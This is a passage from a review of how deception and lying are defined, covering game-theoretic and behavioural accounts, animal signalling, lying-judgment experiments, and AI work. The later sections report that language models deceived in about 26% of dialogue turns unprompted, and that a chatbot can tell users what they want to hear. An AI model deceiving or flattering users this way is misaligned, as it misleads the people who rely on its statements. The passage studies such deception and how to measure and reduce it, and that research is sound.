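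When the signaller is weak, the opponent falsely believes that it is strong. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended regardless of what it observed. This meets all the conditions for deception, but the signaller has not lied, because defending a position has no accepted meaning.

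As in Sobel's account, the speaker can deceive a hearer who makes no errors of judgment. Nine in ten signallers are strong, so the opponent's best response is to hold back.

Because the definition of belief refers only to actions, it can be applied to a computer program or a company as easily as to a person. But it also makes belief depend on the stakes. For example, the buyer who gains 1 from a sound car and loses 2 from an unsound one buys only if his credence that the car is sound is above two thirds. If his credence is 0.6, he doesn't buy. He would also not buy if he had seen that the car was unsound, but he would buy if he had seen that it was sound. So by the definition he believes the car is unsound, although he thinks it more likely to be sound. The definition also implies that a hearer whose choices don't depend on a claim has no belief about it, so nobody can deceive him about it.

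### The speaker who shares the false belief

The signaller in the war game observes its own type, so it cannot make an honest mistake. A mechanic can.

Suppose the mechanic earns a commission on every sale but is scrupulous and always reports her test result honestly. An unsound car passes the test, she says "the car is sound", and the buyer believes her and buys it. She intended the sale. If buyers were going to buy every car that passed, she would have been just as happy to say nothing. The buyer's belief is also false, so the first two parts of the definition are satisfied, and whether she deceived him depends on her own belief.

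She said what she would have said if she had observed that the car was sound. If she had observed that it was unsound, she would have said so. She therefore believes that it is sound and has not deceived him. An honest colleague whose test gave the right answer would behave the same way.

### The speaker who would have said it anyway

This works only because the honest mechanic's words depend on what she sees. Suppose instead that 90% of cars are sound, so buying is a good bet even without learning anything from the mechanic. Buyers take silence as a sign that something is wrong. A less scrupulous mechanic on commission calls every car sound, and people buy them.

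A mechanic tests an unsound car and it passes. Her credence that it is sound is about 0.99, and she tells the buyer that it is sound. But she would have said the same if it had failed, or if she had seen a crack in the engine, so by the behavioural definition she believes neither that the car is sound nor that it is unsound. The belief condition that cleared her honest colleague of deception therefore can't clear her, even though her information was wrong and matched what she said, because she no more believes what she told the buyer than a mechanic who has hidden a failed test.

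The signaller in the war game is also a speaker of this kind. It has just observed that it is weak, but because it would defend whether weak or strong, it has no belief about its own strength under the definition. Sahbane and colleagues write in their worked example that the signaller does not believe that it is weak. They presumably meant "strong", since that is the claim at issue, but on their definition the signaller believes neither. If it had received a faulty report that it was strong, it would have behaved the same way and would still have had no belief about its strength under the definition.

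Whether the unscrupulous mechanic has deceived the buyer depends on which other policy we compare hers with. If the alternative is to say nothing about any car, she intends every sale, including this one, so she has deceived him. If the alternative is to report honestly, she intends only the sales of cars that failed, because an honest report would have sold this car too. In that case she hasn't deceived him. This second verdict seems better, but it follows from the definition of intention, not from her belief that the car was sound.

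One could reply that she should count as a deceiver, since she was ready to say "sound" whatever she found. She is indifferent to the truth, but Stokke and Fallis distinguish indifference from having no belief, and the behavioural definition does not. A more promising reply is that her other choices might reveal a belief she conceals when selling the car. For example, she might lend it to her daughter after a pass but not after a fail. The definition can use such evidence only if the game includes those choices.

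A speaker who responds to what it observes is easier to classify, even when it deceives. In a second game from Sahbane and colleagues, the speaker sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and the hearer tries to guess it from the speaker's report. Nine times in ten, the speaker does best if the hearer guesses correctly. The rest of the time, it gains more if the hearer guesses the next number up (with 0 following 2), so it can report 1 when it sees 0. The hearer still does best to follow the speaker's reports, because they are right 90% of the time. When the speaker deceives in this way, it would have reported 2 had it seen 1, so it does not believe its own report. A helpful speaker that misread a 0 as a 1 would also report 1, but its report would reveal an honest belief that the number was 1.

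The definition has another gap, whether or not the speaker is responsive. It requires the speaker to cause the hearer's decision, but not his false belief. Suppose a neighbour has already convinced a buyer that a car is sound. A mechanic knows it isn't, but persuades him to buy it by truthfully pointing out how cheap it is. She intends his decision, and he falsely believes the car is sound while she doesn't. She has exploited his mistake, but the definition in the Stanford survey would also require her to have caused it.

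### Observing an intention

If intention depends on what an agent would do with the effect guaranteed, an observer can sometimes test for it by guaranteeing the effect and watching what the agent does. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the right answer for an agent that always chooses the best policy in changed circumstances and switches policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

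They tried this test informally on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. By this test, the model gave its first answer in order to get him an ambulance.

Another of their examples is less convincing. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. It more likely refused because his remark made the request look more dangerous. A change in behaviour shows what an agent intended only if nothing else that matters to the agent has changed.

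### Truths told in order to be disbelieved

For human speakers, the clearest evidence that a message's literal truth can fail to match the speaker's intention to inform or deceive comes from a game introduced in *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005). A sender knows how much two options, A and B, would pay each player. He tells the receiver either "Option A will earn you more money than Option B" or the reverse. The receiver, who knows nothing else about the payoffs, then chooses an option for both of them. Option A always pays the receiver more and B always pays the sender more, so the message recommending A is true and the one recommending B is false.

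Gneezy measured deception by how often senders chose the false message. They chose it more often when they had more to gain, and less often when the receiver had more to lose. But a sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what he recommends can deceive her by telling the truth. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia later acknowledged this problem with the procedure.

Sutter (2007) ran the game with 285 pairs of players in Jena for *Deception through telling the truth?!*, a working paper that the *Economic Journal* published in 2009. After sending a message, each sender said which option he expected the receiver to choose.

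| | Small gain, small loss | Small gain, large loss | Large gain, large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff from A and from B | €5, €6 | €5, €6 | €5, €15 |
| Receiver's payoff from A and from B | €6, €5 | €15, €5 | €15, €5 |
| False message, expects the receiver to choose B | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| False message, expects A | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| True message, expects A | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| True message, expects B | 25% | 28% | 32% |

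Sutter counts every sender who expected the receiver to choose B as intending to deceive. This raises the share of deceivers from 44%, 35% and 59% in the three versions to 67%, 61% and 89%. In the version with the most to gain, only about a fifth of the senders who told the truth expected the receiver to act on it.

These senders resemble Augustine's man who truthfully warns a distrustful traveller about robbers. The causal definition correctly counts them as deceivers when their plan succeeds, whether or not their message was true. If the receiver chooses B, the sender has intentionally caused her decision, and she falsely believes that B pays her more, while he doesn't believe it.

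Most of the plans probably failed, however. Receivers followed the message in 72% of cases, so a typical sender who told the truth hoping to be disbelieved would have helped the receiver. He intended to deceive her but failed. Prodan and Visu-Petra (2022) observe in *The Art of Telling the Truth to Deceive* that truth can be the better strategy in highly competitive settings, where people expect to be deceived.

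Sutter considered other reasons why someone might tell the truth while expecting the receiver to choose B. A sender might think it wrong to lie whatever the result, or want to help the receiver but fear that she won't trust him. He might also expect her to choose B regardless of what he says. To find out senders' reasons, Sutter had 68 pairs of teams of two or three people play the same game, and filmed the sending teams as they talked.

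The teams looked more honest than the individuals, since only about a quarter of them sent the false message. But 37 of the 52 teams that sent the true message expected the receivers to choose B, and 34 of those 37 said on film that they would earn more because the receivers wouldn't believe them. The other three wanted to avoid lying. Some teams noticed that the receivers might anticipate this and trust the message, in which case a lie would be better, unless the receivers foresaw that too. Every team that discussed this problem sent the true message.

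### Telling schemers from pessimists

The films show what the teams were thinking, but individual senders decide in silence, and a sender who has just deceived someone may also lie about what he expected. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, therefore added another game. It uses the same payoffs and messages, but the receiver makes no choice, and the sender's message determines which option both players get. A sender who cares mainly about money will recommend B here, because he doesn't have to predict how a receiver will respond. One who tells the truth on principle will still recommend A, even if he thinks people are too suspicious to believe him.

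The 593 senders, recruited online in the United States, played both games in random order. Each sender is one of eight types, depending on their two messages and one stated expectation.

| Message when the receiver chooses | Option he expects her to choose | Message when the sender decides | Classed as intending to deceive? | Senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | B | False | Yes | 41 |
| True | B | True | No | 27 |
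| True | A | True | No | 177 |
| True | A | False | Yes | 56 |
| False | A | True | No | 18 |
| False | A | False | Yes | 51 |
| False | B | False | Yes | 187 |
| False | B | True | Yes | 36 |

Sutter's method would class the 68 senders in the top two rows as deceivers. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues conclude that 27 of them were only pessimists, who told the truth in both games. Conversely, 69 senders sent a false message and said they expected the receiver to choose A, as if they had lied to help her. But 51 of these chose B when the decision was theirs, so their stated expectation looks like an excuse. The new method classes 62.5% of senders as intending to deceive, compared with 49.1% under Sutter's.

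Most of this increase is less secure than the finding about pessimists. It depends partly on the 56 senders who told the truth, said they expected to be believed, and then recommended B when the decision was theirs. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suspect these senders had hoped to be disbelieved and were hiding it. But they admit that some of the senders may have told the truth because they were unsure what the receiver would do, although the study found no sign that uncertainty affected which message senders chose. They also admit that some senders may have different preferences in the two games.

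A sender's preferences might reasonably differ between the two games. In the game where the receiver chooses, a false message can lead her into a choice she would not otherwise have made. In the other game she has no choice to make, and under the causal definition nobody can deceive her. Someone who likes money but is reluctant to mislead a person who relies on him could honestly recommend A in the first game and take the money in the second. If all 56 were like this, the share of senders who intended to deceive would fall to 53%.

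## Deception defined by its effects and beneficiaries

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer passing males of another genus, *Photinus*, with the mating signal of the males' own species, and eat the males that approach. Many people would call this deception, although the female presumably has no thoughts about what a male believes, and researchers can't ask her what she expects as they can with human senders. To cover such cases, many researchers on animal signals drop the requirement of intention. On their view, a sender deceives if it benefits from sending a misleading signal.

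Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why a definition of deception can refer to benefit instead of intention. The definition has to exclude signals that mislead by accident. Intention does this for people, and benefit can do it for animals, because natural selection makes a signal more common when it benefits the sender. It is then no accident that the signal keeps misleading receivers. The benefit may also go to the sender's relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The same reasoning covers simple programs. In the models that *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses, a "reward" is whatever makes a behaviour happen more often, whether or not anyone enjoys it.

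### Skyrms's definition

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this view its best-known formal version in his book *Signals* (2010). He wanted a theory that would apply even to bacteria, so his probabilities are not anyone's credences. They depend only on how common each state is and how often the sender uses each signal in it. His definition has three steps:

- A signal carries information about a state if it changes that state's probability.
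- The information is misinformation if the signal lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that does not obtain.
- The signal is deceptive if the sender sends misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

Skyrms decides who benefits and who loses by comparing each party's payoff with what it would have received if the receiver had known the state for certain.

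Fallis and Lewis illustrate the definition with one of Skyrms's own games, which they turn into a story about an imaginary species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and the three types are equally common. A female signals to a male, who then decides where they will mate. In each cell below, the first number is her payoff and the second is his.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
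|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the two types that send it. He would get 5 on average by choosing either dry land or water, and 8 by choosing the beach, so he chooses the beach.

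If the female is amphibious, her signal has raised the probability of a false state, "terrestrial", from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition she has deceived him, and so has a terrestrial female who sends the same signal. Skyrms used a modified version of this game to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Every signal in that version counts as deceptive, and the arrangement is still an equilibrium.

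### Misinformed but more accurate

The trouble with this verdict is that the male has learned something true, that the female is not aquatic. Fallis and Lewis compare him to someone watching a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. The watcher turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The watcher's probabilities for the three cups go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did. One false state has become more probable, but nobody would say that looking under the cup misled the watcher.

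Squared error, the penalty in the forecasting example, confirms this. If the ball is under the second cup and we add up the errors for all three, the total before and after is

$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\approx 0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+0^2=0.50$$

The example is not a freak. Whenever evidence rules out one of several states, the probabilities of the remaining states have to rise, and if at least two remain, one of them is false. Skyrms's test can also count each of two pieces of evidence as misinformation when together they plainly help. Suppose the first of three states is the true one, and the probabilities change twice:

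| | True state | First false state | Second false state | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| After the first signal | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.56 |
| After the second signal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.38 |

The first signal raises the probability of one false state and the second raises the probability of the other, so both are misinformation. Yet after both signals, the receiver assigns a higher probability to the true state and lower probabilities to both false ones than before.

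Fallis and Lewis therefore propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. By this standard, the females who share a mating signal withhold information but do not mislead anyone, and the signals in Skyrms's reply to Kant do not mislead either. Sobel's definition gives the same result because the female had no way to leave the male better informed. The only other signal in use would have convinced him that she was aquatic.

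The repair needs a measure of accuracy, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the measures in the literature, because those measures agree about all their examples. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a case where the measures disagree. In the comment's example, you are looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of you. Two thirds of witnesses tell you where it is, and the rest send you in the opposite direction. The object is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Knowing the odds, you give south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, so you walk south, away from the object.

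The probability you assign to the true state has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so you are better informed by the logarithmic rule, which depends only on that probability. But your squared error has also risen, from 0.75 to 0.89, because you now put so much weight on one wrong answer. Squared error describes what happened to you much better, so a definition based on accuracy must specify which measure it uses.

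### Which benefit counts

Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's baseline for benefit. In a second game there are only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers, and an amphibious female uses three signals:

| Signal | How often she sends it | Male's probability that she is amphibious | Where he takes her | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/8 | 1/3 | Dry land | 4 | 0 |
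| Second | 3/8 | 1 | Water | 0 | 10 |
| Third | 1/4 | 1/2 | Beach | 12 | 6 |

The first signal misleads the male on any measure, because it lowers the probability of the truth from 1/2 to 1/3. It also meets Skyrms's definition, because it gives the female a payoff of 4 and she would get nothing if he knew her type. But the third signal would give her 12 without misleading him. Her average payoff is 4.5, and under the evolutionary process that Skyrms normally assumes, signals with below-average payoffs become rarer, so the first signal could be a mistake that selection is removing.

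One could look at the female's whole strategy instead of the single signal. Averaged over both types of female, the strategy has a payoff of 8.3, compared with 6 for revealing their type every time and 12 for always sending the same uninformative signal. The strategy that includes the misleading signal is therefore an improvement if their ancestors revealed everything, but a change for the worse if they revealed nothing. So whether benefit explains the signal depends on history, which Skyrms's definition leaves out.

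### After the receivers have adjusted

The accuracy test has an awkward consequence for the firefly example in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*. A male exploring part of a forest will find a mate there with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, but then predators begin to copy the mating flash, and over many generations the males adjust.

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing | Squared error if a predator is there |
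|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.06 |
| After a flash, before males adjust | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| After a flash, once males have adjusted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.89 |

At first the predator's flash makes males much less accurate. Once they have adjusted, it makes a male more accurate than he was before he saw it, because it rules out "nothing", as in the cup game. Fallis and Lewis admit that the predator still seems deceptive, but they call her sneaky instead, because preventing someone from learning more only keeps him in the dark. Other philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, think that preventing someone from becoming better informed can be enough for deception. Sobel similarly compares a message with the others the speaker could have sent.

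Another comment on the post makes a good objection to calling the adjusted male better informed, which is that his belief about mates has got worse even though his belief about predators has improved. There is no mate, and the flash has doubled the probability he assigns to there being one. If we had divided the states only into "mate" and "no mate", his squared error would have risen from 0.22 to 0.89. The predator exploits this error, because the possibility of a mate draws the male closer.

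Allowing for the possibility of lies does not always make a lie less effective. Another comment describes a population in which 98% always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, while the other 2% are evil and lie. Knowing these proportions, you ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. Your credence that he is good rises from 0.49 to 0.96. If he is one of the liars, he has misled you about as much as he could have hoped, even though you updated correctly on his answer.

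Another way to keep the ordinary verdict is to give the signal a meaning that mimicry can't change. As the post explains, Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett take a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A female *Photinus* and a male both gain when he finds her, so the flash means "a mate is here", and the predator's flash is false however well the males have adjusted. In another paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis also argue for an account of content on which mimicry misleads and deceives the receiver. Both proposals bring back something like accepted meaning, which Skyrms's probabilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

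### Deception inside a fair bargain

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, accepts that Skyrms's definition captures an important part of what we mean by deception, but objects to describing the sender as a manipulator. He thinks of the two parties as jointly building a channel that turns states into actions. Each of them has a measure of how badly the channel works, which engineers call distortion. If an action earns a party $p$ in some state, its distortion is

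$$d=\frac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest payoffs in that party's table, so 0 is the best result and 1 the worst.

In the game with three types of female, the shared signal gives females an average distortion of 0 and males 0.133. In another equilibrium, males learn enough to choose their favourite place every time, so their average distortion is 0 and the females' is 0.533. Martínez considers the point halfway between the two, where each side gives up half of what it could have gained from the other. This can happen if terrestrial females signal "beach" 70% of the time and amphibious females do so 30% of the time. The rest of the time, both types name the place the male prefers, as aquatic females always do.

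A male who receives the "beach" signal gives "terrestrial" a probability of 0.7 and "amphibious" 0.3. If the female is amphibious, the probability he gives to the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 0.3, and his squared error has risen from 0.67 to 0.98. The signal misleads him by both Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's, and she gains from it in Skyrms's sense. So an evenly balanced compromise can contain deceptive signals. Martínez adds that receivers also have power, since they can refuse to take certain actions. He argues that if the equilibrium that favours females involves manipulation, so does the one that favours males.

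But the same bargain is possible without any misleading signals. If the females always revealed their type, and the males chose the beach for 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones, every average payoff would be the same. We therefore can't use the fairness of the arrangement to determine whether a particular signal deceives. Similarly, a dealer whose sales have benefited a buyer for years may still have deceived him about a particular car.

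The forum post *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* agrees that the parties build their code together, but still seeks to distinguish signals that help a receiver match his actions to the world from signals that control what he does. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against masks to save them for doctors. The agency may have done well if judged only by who ends up with masks. Readers answered that the agency would also lose credibility, which a model of a single exchange leaves out.

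### A functional definition for AI systems

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the subject, take over the functional approach so that they don't have to settle whether an AI system has intentions. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. They classify the signal as deceptive under three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, which may be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.
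2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, under some model of how the receiver decides.
3. The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaller's belief, though it need not be false.

The third condition matters most for a misinformed speaker. When the scrupulous mechanic on commission has a test that passes an unsound car, she gains from the sale and the buyer acts rationally. But he ends up with her own credence of 0.9, so she has not deceived him. Skyrms's games don't cover her case, because his senders observe the state itself. If we apply his definition to her anyway, she counts as deceiving the buyer, because she has lowered his probability that the car is unsound from 0.5 to 0.1 and gained at his expense, as she will whenever her test makes the same error. One could reply that her policy of reporting the result persists because the test is usually right, but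 Skyrms's comparison of payoffs doesn't take that into account.

Chen and colleagues' definition gives the better verdict because it refers to a mental state. It does not require intention, but anyone applying it must know what the signaller believes. That belief could be defined by behaviour, as in the causal account, but then a system that would say the same thing whatever it observed would have no belief for the receiver's belief to differ from.

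The survey also describes observable signs that separate deception from hallucination, which is an AI system's production of false or unfounded content. An invented citation that happens to please a user is only an error. It becomes deception when the system is more likely to invent citations the more it gains from them, does so repeatedly in similar contexts, and affects what users believe and do in a way that benefits the system. Chen and colleagues say that observers can use these signs to identify a strategy without having to infer intent.

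The signs don't distinguish deception from honest mistakes, though. Suppose a chatbot's training data contained a popular error about diet, and further training on users' ratings strengthened the error because users like to hear it. The chatbot repeats it reliably, more often where it earns better ratings, and people act on it, so all three signs are present. If the chatbot has no better information, it is sincerely wrong, but if it does, it is telling users what they want to hear. To distinguish these cases, researchers need tests that elicit the model's own belief.

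The survey's definition of *sustained* deception makes the problem worse by changing the standard. A series of signals is deceptive if the receiver's beliefs keep departing from the truth in a way that benefits the signaller. For example, a mechanic might trust a broken testing machine that passes every car, and report each pass honestly. No single report is deceptive, because her buyers always share her belief, but the series counts as sustained deception because the buyers are often wrong and she keeps earning commissions.

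### Measuring a listener's errors

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, use the truth as their standard throughout. They describe a situation by a list of features that are each true (1) or false (0), written $\phi$, and compare this list with the listener's beliefs before and after a conversation. If the speaker makes $n$ statements and the listener's beliefs go from $b^0$ to $b^n$, the belief misalignment is

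$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b^{\,n}\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b^{\,0}\rVert_1\Big)$$

The bars mean that we add up the differences over all the features. If the beliefs are yes-or-no answers, this sum is the number the listener has wrong. The score is positive if he has more wrong at the end than at the start, and negative if he has fewer.

The measure can detect true but misleading statements. In one example, a customer wants five features in a laptop, including low weight, long battery life and a touchscreen. When he asks about the touchscreen, a support agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer believes the laptop has all five features, but it has only two. A language model acting as judge found no deceptive statements in the conversation, because the agent never said anything clearly false.

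Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four tasks: a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over books, hats and balls in a game called Deal or No Deal. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. The table shows each measure's correlation with their ratings, where 1 is perfect.

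| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of statements that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of statements that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The two measures that track the listener's beliefs did best. The gap between them is small for 60 dialogues, which is surprising because the second gives an honest speaker a high score for correcting someone's mistakes.

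The study's best-known result is that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns even when nobody tells them to. This figure matches the average, over the four tasks, of the share of statements that the judge model called deceptive, so it does not seem to come from belief misalignment. The judge was asked whether the response *intends* to deceive, so its instructions relied on intention, which the functional approach had set aside.

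The average belief misalignment without instructions to deceive was 0.41, which is a score, not a share of turns. Raw scores in the house task run from about −1 to 0.5, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescale them to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, a conversation that left the buyer as accurate as before would score 0.67. The house task average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers usually finished better informed than they began.

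Some results also suggest that the measure picks up more than deception. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of eight now superseded models in the study, played a house seller and scored 0.68 with no special instructions, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that a model told to be truthful may overcompensate with caveats that confuse the buyer, which would explain the score of 0.75.

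When Abdulhai and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep belief misalignment low, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its success at the selling task also fell, from 0.52 before this training to 0.40 after.

### Where the two AI definitions part

The table below applies the definitions to a mechanic who earns a commission and a buyer who believes what she says. The first column combines Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test with Skyrms's benefit test, and the second uses the survey's conditions for a single signal.

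| | Less accurate, and she benefits | *AI Deception* | Positive belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth about an unsound car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accidental truth | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree when the mechanic is right about the car and disagree when she is wrong. In the last row, she hides a failed test, but the test was mistaken and the buyer gets a sound car. The survey's conditions count this as deception because the buyer's belief differs from hers, but belief misalignment scores her the same as an honest mechanic.

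The two standards rarely differ in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments, because the speaker receives the true facts. For example, the house seller's instructions list which features the house really has. The standards agree if the speaker believes this list, but a model that faithfully repeated an incorrect list would be scored as deceptive.

Even a speaker who has the facts may not believe them. In one of the nutrition dialogues, the stipulated truth is that giving up all carbohydrates boosts energy. The nutritionist says that doing so can lower energy in the short term, though it may help in the long run, and that many people do better on a balanced diet. The patient stops believing that giving up carbohydrates would help, and Abdulhai and colleagues describe the nutritionist as moderately deceptive. But the reply is close to ordinary dietary advice, which presumably appeared many times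 in the model's training data, so the model may have believed what it told the patient.

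## Whether truth or belief should be the test

A mechanic who tells a buyer that an unsound car is sound may have trusted a faulty test or hidden a failed one. The buyer ends up with the same false belief and the same repair bill either way, but under definitions based on belief, the mechanic lied only in the second case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the dictionary's definition as too narrow because it also requires the statement to be false. The better test depends partly on how people use the word "lie" and partly on why we are judging the speaker.

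### What people call a lie

In four of Coleman and Kay's eight stories (1981), the speaker has a false belief. In one, Katerina, who hasn't studied for an arithmetic test, tells her mother that she is sick, and finds to her surprise that she really is. In another, a nurse who has confused two charts tells a surgeon the wrong operation for a patient. Readers said whether each speaker had lied and how sure they were that others would agree, and the two answers together gave a score from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). Katerina's average score was 5.16, and 50 of the 68 readers said that she had lied.

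To rank the three features, Coleman and Kay compared stories that differed in exactly two of them. Katerina makes a true statement that she believes is false. In another story, Pigfoot tells his disapproving mother that he is "going by the candy store", which he wrongly thinks is on his way to the pool hall, so he believes his false statement. Both mean to deceive, so a higher score for Katerina shows that disbelief counts for more than falsity. Coleman and Kay concluded that disbelief was the most important feature, followed by the intention to deceive and then falsity, as quoted by hellog〜英語史ブログ (2016), a blog on the history of English.

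However, the stories differ in many other ways, and the readers knew what the study was about. *The Truth about Lying* (Turri and Turri, 2015) used closely matched stories instead. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. In one version he says "her brother's house", an honest mistake, and in the other he says "the grocery store", an accidental truth.

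In the first experiment, 170 people answered a yes-or-no question about Jacob. Half were asked whether he lied and half whether he told the truth, to control for any tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. If answering that he did not tell the truth counts as accusing him of lying, 78% accused him when his statement was accidentally true and 8% when it was an honest mistake.

Turri and Turri suspected the first figure was too high, because people might have answered from Jacob's point of view, or called him a liar because they disapproved of him and had no other way to express it. So they gave 167 new people four options that separated what Jacob tried to do from what he did. For the accidental truth, 88% said he "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and only 2 of 41 said he had succeeded. In a third experiment, with 80 people, 10% said he "actually did lie" and the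 rest said he "only thinks he lied". When his statement was false as well as dishonest, 90% said he did lie. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

### How the answer options change the result

Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), replied that the new options had confused people. If lying is saying what one disbelieves, somebody who tries to lie and speaks has almost always lied, so an option that separates trying to lie from actually lying makes little sense. Readers then look for another difference the option could mark, and the obvious one in the story is that Jacob's statement turned out to be true.

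They tested this by adding a few words to the same options, so that Jacob either lied "although what he said turned out to be true" or failed to lie because it turned out to be true. Most people now said that he had lied. The researchers also wrote a story in which Jacob makes a promise, tries to keep it and can't. Most people chose "tried to make a promise but failed" over "succeeded in making a promise", although he plainly made one. They presumably used "failed" to say that he didn't keep it.

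A second round of the argument used a story about Karen, who wrongly thinks her children swam in a neighbour's pool and tells the neighbour they didn't. The results for both stories are below.

| Options for a speaker who accidentally told the truth | Share choosing that the speaker lied |
|---|---|
| Jacob: yes or no | 78% |
| Jacob: "succeeded in telling a lie" or "failed to tell a lie" | 5% |
| Jacob: "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied" | 10% |
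| Jacob: succeeded or failed, with a reminder that his statement was true | 72% |
| Jacob: did lie or only thinks he did, with the same reminder | 81% |
| Karen: yes or no | 73% |
| Karen: thinks she lied and did, or thinks she lied but "did not actually lie" | 26% |
| Karen: lied although her statement was true, or did not lie because it was true | 82% |

Two follow-up experiments examined what people had meant. In one, half of the 300 participants were told to answer from their own point of view, using all the facts in the story. The instruction made no difference, so people don't seem to call Karen a liar only because they see things from her point of view. In the other, 266 people chose "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie". When asked on the next page how to classify that answer, 154 of them (58%) said it meant Karen did lie.

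These results favour the belief test, at least for English speakers. The low figures come only from wordings that many people seem to have misread. With the plain question and the most explicit one, about three quarters of people or more answer as the belief test predicts, but roughly a quarter still give the other answer. Falsity also somewhat influences the rest, since in other experiments the speed at which people sorted statements into lies and non-lies depended on whether the statements were true. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) still held that falsity is essential to lying.

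Words like "true" and "false" may not be a reliable measure either. Boston College researchers found that even people who knew the facts were more likely to call a claim false if they thought its source meant to deceive. So someone who says a dishonest speaker "did not tell the truth" may be commenting on the speaker's honesty.

There is much less disagreement about the honest mistake. Even with four options, 88% said that Jacob, who was sincere but mistaken, "tried to tell the truth but failed", meaning that he neither lied nor told the truth.

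### Children and other languages

Younger children put more weight on whether a statement is true when deciding if it is a lie. In *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, Cantarero, Król and colleagues (2025) showed comic strips to 194 children. Those aged 5 and 6 were more likely than those aged 9 and 10 to call false statements lies.

Some adults do the same. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, gave Coleman and Kay's stories, slightly adapted, to 102 Indonesian speakers. These speakers gave the girl who was really ill a score of 3.27, compared with 4.67 to 5.95 in studies of other languages. They gave the mistaken nurse 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 for American, Arab and Hungarian respondents. For each feature of a lie, the eight stories contain four pairs that differ only in that feature. Averaged over those pairs, falsity raised the Indonesian score by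 about 3.1 points, the intention to deceive by 1.4 and disbelief by 0.7.

The respondents' comments suggest a second way to interpret the nurse's score. One wrote that she "pretended she knew the answer", criticizing her for overconfidently making a claim without enough grounds as much as for being wrong. Others mentioned how much harm the mistake could do.

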